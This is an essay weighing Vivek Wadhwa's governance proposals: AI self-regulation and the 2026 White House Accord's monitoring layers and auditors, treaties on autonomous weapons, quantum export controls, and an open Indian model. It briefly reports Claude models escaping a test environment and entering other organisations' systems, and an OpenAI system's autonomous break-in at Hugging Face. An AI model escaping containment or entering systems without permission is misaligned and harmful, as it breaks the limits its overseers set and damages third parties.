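Defenders of self-regulation start with the companies' technical knowledge, as Wadhwa did in 2018. President Trump made the same point in September 2026, telling reporters that it was "very hard" for outsiders to get into such complex models. The companies do see problems first. Anthropic, for example, reported four cases in which its Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. This is a reason to consult the companies, but not to give them the final say. Drug regulators rely on data from the manufacturer's own trials and still decide whether the drug goes on sale.

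Officials may also regulate badly. The Commerce Department's use of export controls against Anthropic in June 2026 gave critics a recent example, and Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* attacks that authority as "unfettered" and "opaque". *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that executives at leading AI companies told Politico the administration's improvised approach did more damage than anything President Biden had proposed. Yet those executives wanted a formal framework because they objected to officials acting without clear rules. Leaving companies to police themselves is only one way to fix that problem.

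Wadhwa himself raises the third objection. He and Gupta complain that the biggest companies were spending heavily on lobbying for "expensive regulation that would lock out startups". For example, if a safety audit costs $5 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of its revenue on the audit, while a start-up with $10 million spends half of its revenue. Start-ups appear to agree. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) reports that founders and investors at San Francisco's Tech Week in October 2026 were delighted with the White House's hands-off policy.

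This is a serious objection to badly designed rules, and lawmakers can partly address it by exempting small developers. It also applies to self-regulation, because large companies can write voluntary standards that suit themselves. In the summer of 2026, AI executives asked the G7 governments to share oversight with them through a common system for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the offer, but including governments and civil society in the process and making the resulting standards enforceable. Wadhwa and Gupta preferred to weaken the incumbents through competition, by having India build AI that anyone could use.

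### The White House Accord

The Accord, the newest test of self-regulation, came after Wadhwa's main texts. None of the titles on Fortune's *Vivek Wadhwa* page from March to May 2025 names an AI company. The Accord is therefore a test of his 2023 argument, and his own opinion of it could differ from what that argument implies.

Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. The layers had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. The deadlines below come from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*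 (Stan, 2026).

| Layer | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment, and keep them from hacking other systems | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess the controls independently | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
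| Independent board committee | Receive the reports and oversee repairs | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The Accord's measures are all voluntary and create no legal duties, though the signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn them into law. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the Accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation but finds that other questions remain unanswered.

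The Accord's largest gaps are in auditing. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that it doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then audit them, or agree to leave the worst risks out of its review. Desai's own firm sells accredited AI audits, so she stands to gain from the stricter qualifications she recommends, but the problem is real. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission who doesn't sell audits, reaches a similar conclusion. Wheeler (2026) argues in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that companies remain free to decide the scope and scale of their own oversight.

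The timetable also has gaps, since companies must hire auditors a month before their minimum standards are due and the auditors have no deadline. The auditors will report to a committee of the company's own board, and at Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes that elect the board. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, has told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But the Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", states no consequences for a company that ignores it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports.

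Some of the same companies have made similar promises before. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and three others promised the White House that they would test their systems' security internally and externally and publish information about risks. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on what they had disclosed about keeping those commitments. The average score was just over half of the available points, and only 17% for protecting model weights (a model's trained parameters) from theft. Companies may do more than these scores suggest, because outsiders can see only what they disclose.

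A simple calculation shows why the missing penalty matters. A company that cares only about profit will keep a promise when

*p* × *L* > *c*

where *c* is the cost of keeping it, *p* is the chance that someone discovers a breach, and *L* is what the company then loses. Suppose a proper security check would delay a model and cost $500 million in sales, and that a breach has a 10% chance of coming to light. The loss would have to exceed $5 billion. A good auditor raises *p*: at 50%, a loss of $1 billion would be enough. But the Accord adds nothing to *L* except embarrassment. Companies do care about their reputations, and some of their leaders care about safety for its own sake, so the formula understates how often they will keep their word. It is most useful for the cases Wadhwa worries about, when a careful choice is expensive and a rival is close behind.

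Other laws may supply some of the penalty that voluntary pledges lack. In 2023 Tech Policy Press' *Three reasons the White House AI commitments are a game changer* suggested that the Federal Trade Commission could use its power over deceptive practices to enforce the earlier pledges. Such enforcement can be slow, as it was with Facebook. The commission accused the company of breaking its privacy promises and in 2012 put it under a binding order, without a fine. It fined Facebook $5 billion for violating that order in 2019, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

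California's SB 53 is more direct, because it lets the state penalise a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework. A company that wrote its Accord commitments into that framework would make them enforceable in California. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far less than the $500 million in the example. Private lawsuits could cost far more. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and the plaintiffs argue that it is liable even though its system acted autonomously.

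## What he would put in place, from treaties to publicly shared AI

Wadhwa doesn't trust the leaders of AI companies to govern themselves. Between 2021 and 2023 he looked first to the world's nations to do it, then to the democracies, and then to India. He wrote the five columns in the table with co-authors, and most of the columns cover the danger at greater length than the remedy.

| Date | Co-author | Who would act | What they would do |
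|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Tarun Wadhwa | All nations | Agree what to allow, with existing treaties as the model |
| July 2021 | Alex Salkever | All nations, once the great powers change course | Halt autonomous weapons and subsidise defences against drones |
| August 2022 | Mauritz Kop | Democratic governments | Control the developers, users and exports of quantum technology |
| May 2023 | Mauritz Kop | Governments, business and researchers | Assess, audit and certify quantum applications |
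| September 2023 | Vinita Gupta | India | Build an open LLM and sell time on a training cloud at cost |

### Treaties as a model

Wadhwa made his broadest proposal with his son Tarun in *The World Must Regulate Tech Before It's Too Late* (2021). They predicted a century's worth of change by 2030 in fields including robotics, digital currencies and renewable energy. They wanted nations to agree on what to allow, what to forbid and how to cooperate. Cultures would disagree about a new gene-editing treatment, for example, but nations had already broadly agreed on chemical weapons, ozone-depleting chemicals, climate change and human rights. The Atlantic Council's *Tarun Wadhwa on why the world must find a way to govern* (2021) quotes a passage in which they credit treaties with creating oversight bodies, pools of capital and consequences for breaking the rules.

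The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone has all of these. Governments report how much of each chemical they produce, a fund helps poorer countries pay for substitutes, and members may not trade the chemicals with countries outside the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sends inspectors to factories and stockpiles. Syria joined in 2013, but investigators later concluded that its air force had kept using chemical weapons. Some of the Wadhwas' other examples are weaker. The Paris climate agreement, for instance, has no penalty for a country that misses its target.

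The Montreal Protocol was also easier to carry out, because a few large companies made most of the chemicals and could sell substitutes, and officials could count the output in tonnes. Governments could count the thousands of specialised chips that a large AI training run needs, but the trained model is a file that anyone who has it can easily copy. A treaty would therefore have a better chance of limiting the training of new models than the spread of existing ones. The Wadhwas do not say which they would want, or which technology should come first.

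They also had little time, since they predicted upheaval in 2030. The Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after chemists first warned about the ozone layer in 1974. A treaty that took as long from March 2021 would come in 2034, four years after the predicted upheaval. Wadhwa had argued in 2014 that good law has to wait for consensus. If so, a treaty would have to wait for consensus in many societies at once.

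The R Street Institute's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* doubts that the largest powers would ever agree. It calls a worldwide AI regulator "both unwise and unlikely to work" and expects bans and pauses to fail, because no major power will give up a capability that its adversaries are pursuing. It also argues that reducing one risk can raise another, including the risk of war. R Street accepts that treaties and sanctions can help with some malicious uses, as they have with nuclear and chemical weapons. The Wadhwas' examples mostly deal with one problem each, so R Street's case against a single global regulator barely applies to them. Its objections apply much more directly to the moratorium Wadhwa wanted on autonomous weapons.

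### Autonomous weapons

Wadhwa and Salkever called for a global moratorium on "killer robots of all kinds" in a July 2021 column that the Australian news site Crikey republished. Their main example was the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that can allegedly find and kill people using facial recognition. A UN report had described such weapons hunting retreating convoys in Libya without a data link to an operator, though it did not establish that one had killed anybody on its own. Wadhwa and Salkever were more worried about drones becoming cheap enough for minor gangs, swarms too large to shoot down, and new wars in regions where a balance of power had kept the peace.

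They knew the technology was unreliable. A strip of paper with "iPod" written on it had led one image-recognition system to mistake an apple for an iPod. They found little comfort in this, because attackers who don't mind killing bystanders don't need much accuracy.

The moratorium would cover only offensive systems, and rich governments would consider subsidising anti-drone defences for poorer countries. But a drone that targets other drones uses much the same cameras, chips and software as one that targets people, and the column gives no test for telling them apart. Inspection would be harder than for chemicals, because a software update could make a remotely piloted drone autonomous after the inspectors had left. An agreement between states would not stop a gang from modifying a shop-bought drone. It would still have some value, because it could stop arms companies from developing and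 openly marketing more capable ones.

Subsidising defences could also lead to drones that are harder to stop. Felix Choussat (2026), writing in AI Frontiers, compares counter-drone technology to antibiotics, which breed resistant bacteria. Many defences jam the radio link between pilot and drone, so armies have a reason to build drones that need no link. Choussat adds that 75% of some types of drone never reach their targets, yet drones have been strategically decisive in Ukraine. At that rate, 250 drones from a swarm of 1,000 would get through. Defences alone are not enough, which supports Wadhwa and Salkever's call for limits on the weapons too.

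In *Attack of the drones*, a later column he wrote alone for Dialogue Review, Wadhwa thought the outlook for a ban was bleak because the United States and China had resisted one. He emphasized accountability more in this column, writing that human judgement is imperfect but someone can be held responsible for it.

In November 2026, after five days of talks at a UN conference, 128 states agreed to start drafting an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). About 100 countries had wanted binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), and the agreement does not settle whether the eventual rules will be binding. ABC News' *Nations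 at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) says in its headline that there was "no firm commitment". R Street's prediction about the major powers has held so far. Its broader claim that many nations would refuse looks weaker, since more than three-quarters of those taking part would accept binding rules.

### Cold War controls for quantum computers

In August 2022 Wadhwa and Kop wrote about quantum computers, which use quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster than ordinary computers. A powerful enough one could break much of the public-key cryptography that protects bank records and private messages. Wadhwa and Kop wanted governments to control developers, users and exports "without delay", and to guard patents and trade secrets as governments had during the Cold War.

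Western governments coordinated their Cold War export controls through a committee called CoCom, which kept lists of goods that members would not sell to communist countries. Wadhwa and Kop propose no equivalent body and do not say how powerful a machine must be before the controls apply. The US Commerce Department set such a threshold in September 2024, when it restricted exports of quantum computers with 34 or more qubits, the basic units of quantum information, depending on their error rates. But export controls only deny buyers what they cannot make themselves, and Wadhwa and Kop report that China had built two of the world's most powerful quantum computers. Controls would probably hold back smaller states more than China, the rival that worries Wadhwa and Kop most.

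The column also gets part of the danger wrong. It suggests that quantum computers might try combinations fast enough to crack encryption "by brute force almost instantaneously". Wadhwa had made a similar claim in a February 2018 Washington Post column, which Insurance Thought Leadership reprinted as *Quantum Computers*. That column compared quantum computing to opening a combination lock by trying every number at once, and said a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the best route between 22 cities. Days later, the quantum computing researcher Scott Aaronson replied in *Review of Vivek Wadhwa's Washington Post column on quantum computing* that a laptop could find the route in a fraction of a second.

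The figure of 1,000 years is close to what it would take to check every route. A round trip through 22 cities has 21!/2 possible routes, or about 2.6 × 10¹⁹. At a billion routes a second, checking them would take about 800 years. But a method from 1962 avoids most of this work by storing the best way through each subset of cities and reusing it. The number of steps is then roughly:

22² × 2²² ≈ 2 billion

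An ordinary laptop can do that in seconds, and newer methods are faster still.

Quantum computers speed up brute-force searches, but only by cutting the number of steps to about its square root. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, so a quantum search would take about 2⁶⁴ steps, or nearly 600 years at a billion steps a second. The enormous speed-ups come in problems with a special structure, such as factoring large numbers, whose difficulty protects RSA encryption. In the comments under Aaronson's post, Wadhwa defended himself by citing the physicist Michelle Simmons and admitted that he struggled with the concepts. Aaronson came to think Simmons shared the responsibility. The brute-force claim appeared in print again four years later.

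RSA is nevertheless in danger, and replacing the vulnerable encryption, as Wadhwa's 2018 column proposed, is a better remedy than the export ban in his 2022 column. The US standards agency, NIST, published its first replacements in August 2024. Unlike an export ban, encryption that resists quantum attack doesn't depend on keeping quantum computers from attackers.

The 2022 controls are also in tension with Wadhwa's call for a "peaceful NATO" for science, published in Fortune in March 2023. In that column, whose ending the Rutgers Bloustein School carries, he urges allies to work together on cancer, poverty and pandemics and condemns "futile techno-nationalist policies". Governments could share medical research and still guard codebreaking machines, but Wadhwa and Kop list drug discovery among the uses of quantum computers, so the same machine could fall under both policies.

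### Audits and certificates

By May 2023 the emphasis had moved from secrecy to supervision. *How to prevent quantum-A.I. hybrids from taking over the world* (Kop and Wadhwa, 2023) drew on the work of a Stanford-led research group, whose tools would assess the likely effects of a quantum application, then monitor and audit it for as long as people used it. The tools would complement binding law, including certification.

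The same tools would suit software that screens loan or job applicants. Wadhwa's April 2022 column in the National Interest was titled *How to End the Harm Caused by Unchecked Algorithms*, and an audit is one obvious way to check an algorithm. But the audits in the 2023 column are for quantum applications, and the column describes AI as a field that governments missed their chance to regulate early.

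Kop and Wadhwa warn that conventional risk assessment can miss harms that arise only when the parts of a complex system interact. They prefer system-safety engineering, which looks at the whole system, including the people who run it. They don't say what an application must do to pass, who would certify it or what would happen if it failed. The unfinished standards for the EU's AI Act show how much depends on such details. They also cite the Collingridge dilemma about when to regulate, but don't propose a way to resolve it.

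### Whether quantum computing is the greater danger

The Next Web's *Counterpoint* (2022) rejected Wadhwa and Kop's ranking the same month. It argues that AI is more dangerous because anyone with internet access and enough determination can build and deploy a model, whereas a quantum computer costs millions or even billions of dollars. It compares AI to a knife and quantum computing to nuclear fusion, which could do immense harm but is available to hardly anyone. It supports regulation but opposes a return to Cold War controls, arguing that physics is not a trade or military secret.

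Wide access makes AI more dangerous but also, as The Next Web acknowledges, harder to control. Wadhwa and Kop could consistently have argued that AI is the greater threat and that quantum computers are the easier target for export controls. Instead, they relied partly on a low opinion of AI, which they said was "as self-aware as a paper clip" and still failed at simple everyday tasks, including driving in unexpected circumstances.

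By November 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis were giving more than half a million rides a week. The company's own analysis of over 270 million miles found that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). The remark about unexpected circumstances has held up better, since California barred Waymo from freeways that same month after several of its cars entered a construction closure.

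Recent work in cryptography casts more doubt on the ranking. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) that one of its models, working with a researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures designed to withstand quantum computers. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. For a 128-bit key, halving the strength cuts an attacker's work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, the same reduction that a quantum search gives. Digg reported in *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (November 2026) that Google DeepMind's agents and human experts had found two weaknesses in an older, 1024-bit form of RSA encryption.

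Nobody had deployed HAWK, and 1024-bit RSA is obsolete, so these discoveries fall well short of the mass codebreaking Wadhwa and Kop feared. But AI running on ordinary computers has started to find the kind of weakness they expected quantum machines to exploit.

### An open model from India

A year after asking for controls on quantum technology, Wadhwa took nearly the opposite position on AI. He and Gupta wanted India to build a large open model from public or properly licensed data, giving less weight to social media posts because so many are toxic. India would also build a training cloud and sell time on it at cost to its own start-ups and researchers, and to the rest of the world. They compared this to large telescopes, where astronomers from everywhere get observing time and the host keeps a small share. They wrote that restrictions on transmission were "no longer useful", because the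 code and weights of models such as Meta's Llama were already circulating.

There are ways to reconcile this with the quantum column. A quantum computer is a delicate machine that few organisations can build, so customs officers can stop one at a border, unlike a file. Quantum computing was also still experimental in 2022, so early controls might have worked, whereas people around the world were already running open AI models. Finally, Wadhwa's fear about quantum computing was that a hostile government would have a codebreaking machine, while with AI he also worried that a few American companies would own it, and open models weaken those companies. But four months earlier, he and Kop had wanted quantum technology to produce "several strong national champions", which makes that last reason less convincing.

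The Llama example does not fully support Wadhwa and Gupta's case, because although nobody can recall weights once they are public, every developer still decides whether to publish its next model. Their safety argument is also hard to reconcile with the drone column, in which Wadhwa and Salkever feared cheap weapons in the hands of "tin-pot despots, terrorists, and rampaging teenagers". An open model can reach the same people, and its maker cannot cut them off. Wadhwa and Gupta answer that sharing the best technology lets the brightest minds counter criminals and rogue states. This is plausible where owners can repair their software quickly, but less so for a hospital running equipment that nobody has updated in years.

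A Chinese model gives some idea of the risk. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from its training. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the precaution removed only about a sixth of the gain. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and anyone with enough computing power can now train the model on the missing material. The example shows how much hacking ability can remain after a developer has tried to reduce it, although the test doesn't count real attacks.

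American restrictions on releasing weights would not have stopped Moonshot. China proposed its own export controls on AI in October 2026, but they exempt technology already public through open-source releases, AsiaOne reported that month in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. Developers can also copy some of a closed model's abilities by training on its answers. Wadhwa and Gupta were right that one country can't keep these abilities to itself for long. Still, the best open models are some months behind the strongest closed ones, and defenders can use those months to find and fix weaknesses. That is an argument for delaying release of the most dangerous abilities, even if nobody can contain them permanently.

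India has since built something like part of the plan. Its government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with about $1.25 billion over five years. By early 2026 the programme offered more than 38,000 AI processors at about 65 rupees an hour, or roughly 75 US cents. The government subsidises that price, so it is better than "at cost", but the programme serves Indian users and not the whole world. Six months on 4,000 processors would cost:

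4,000 × 24 hours × 180 days × $0.75 ≈ $13 million

Wadhwa and Gupta estimated the cost of training one version of a model at tens of millions. Companies like Vionix, Wadhwa's diagnostics start-up, stand to gain from cheap computing in India.

Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru company with government support, launched models of 30 billion and 105 billion parameters in February 2026 and published their weights the next month. Both are much smaller than Moonshot's Kimi K2, a 2025 model with about a trillion parameters. India now has its own open models, but the strongest competition to Silicon Valley's closed models comes from Chinese companies.

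Openness has also brought less transparency than Wadhwa and Gupta expected. They pointed to the open operating system Linux as proof of what a community can do. A programmer can read Linux's code and correct a faulty line, but a model's weights are billions of numbers, and researchers can explain only some of what those numbers do.

The telescope comparison has a similar weakness. Astronomers can do little harm with a telescope, but a customer of a training cloud could build a hacking tool as easily as a cancer test. If India opened its cloud to the world, somebody would have to decide which customers to turn away, and Wadhwa and Gupta do not say who that would be.
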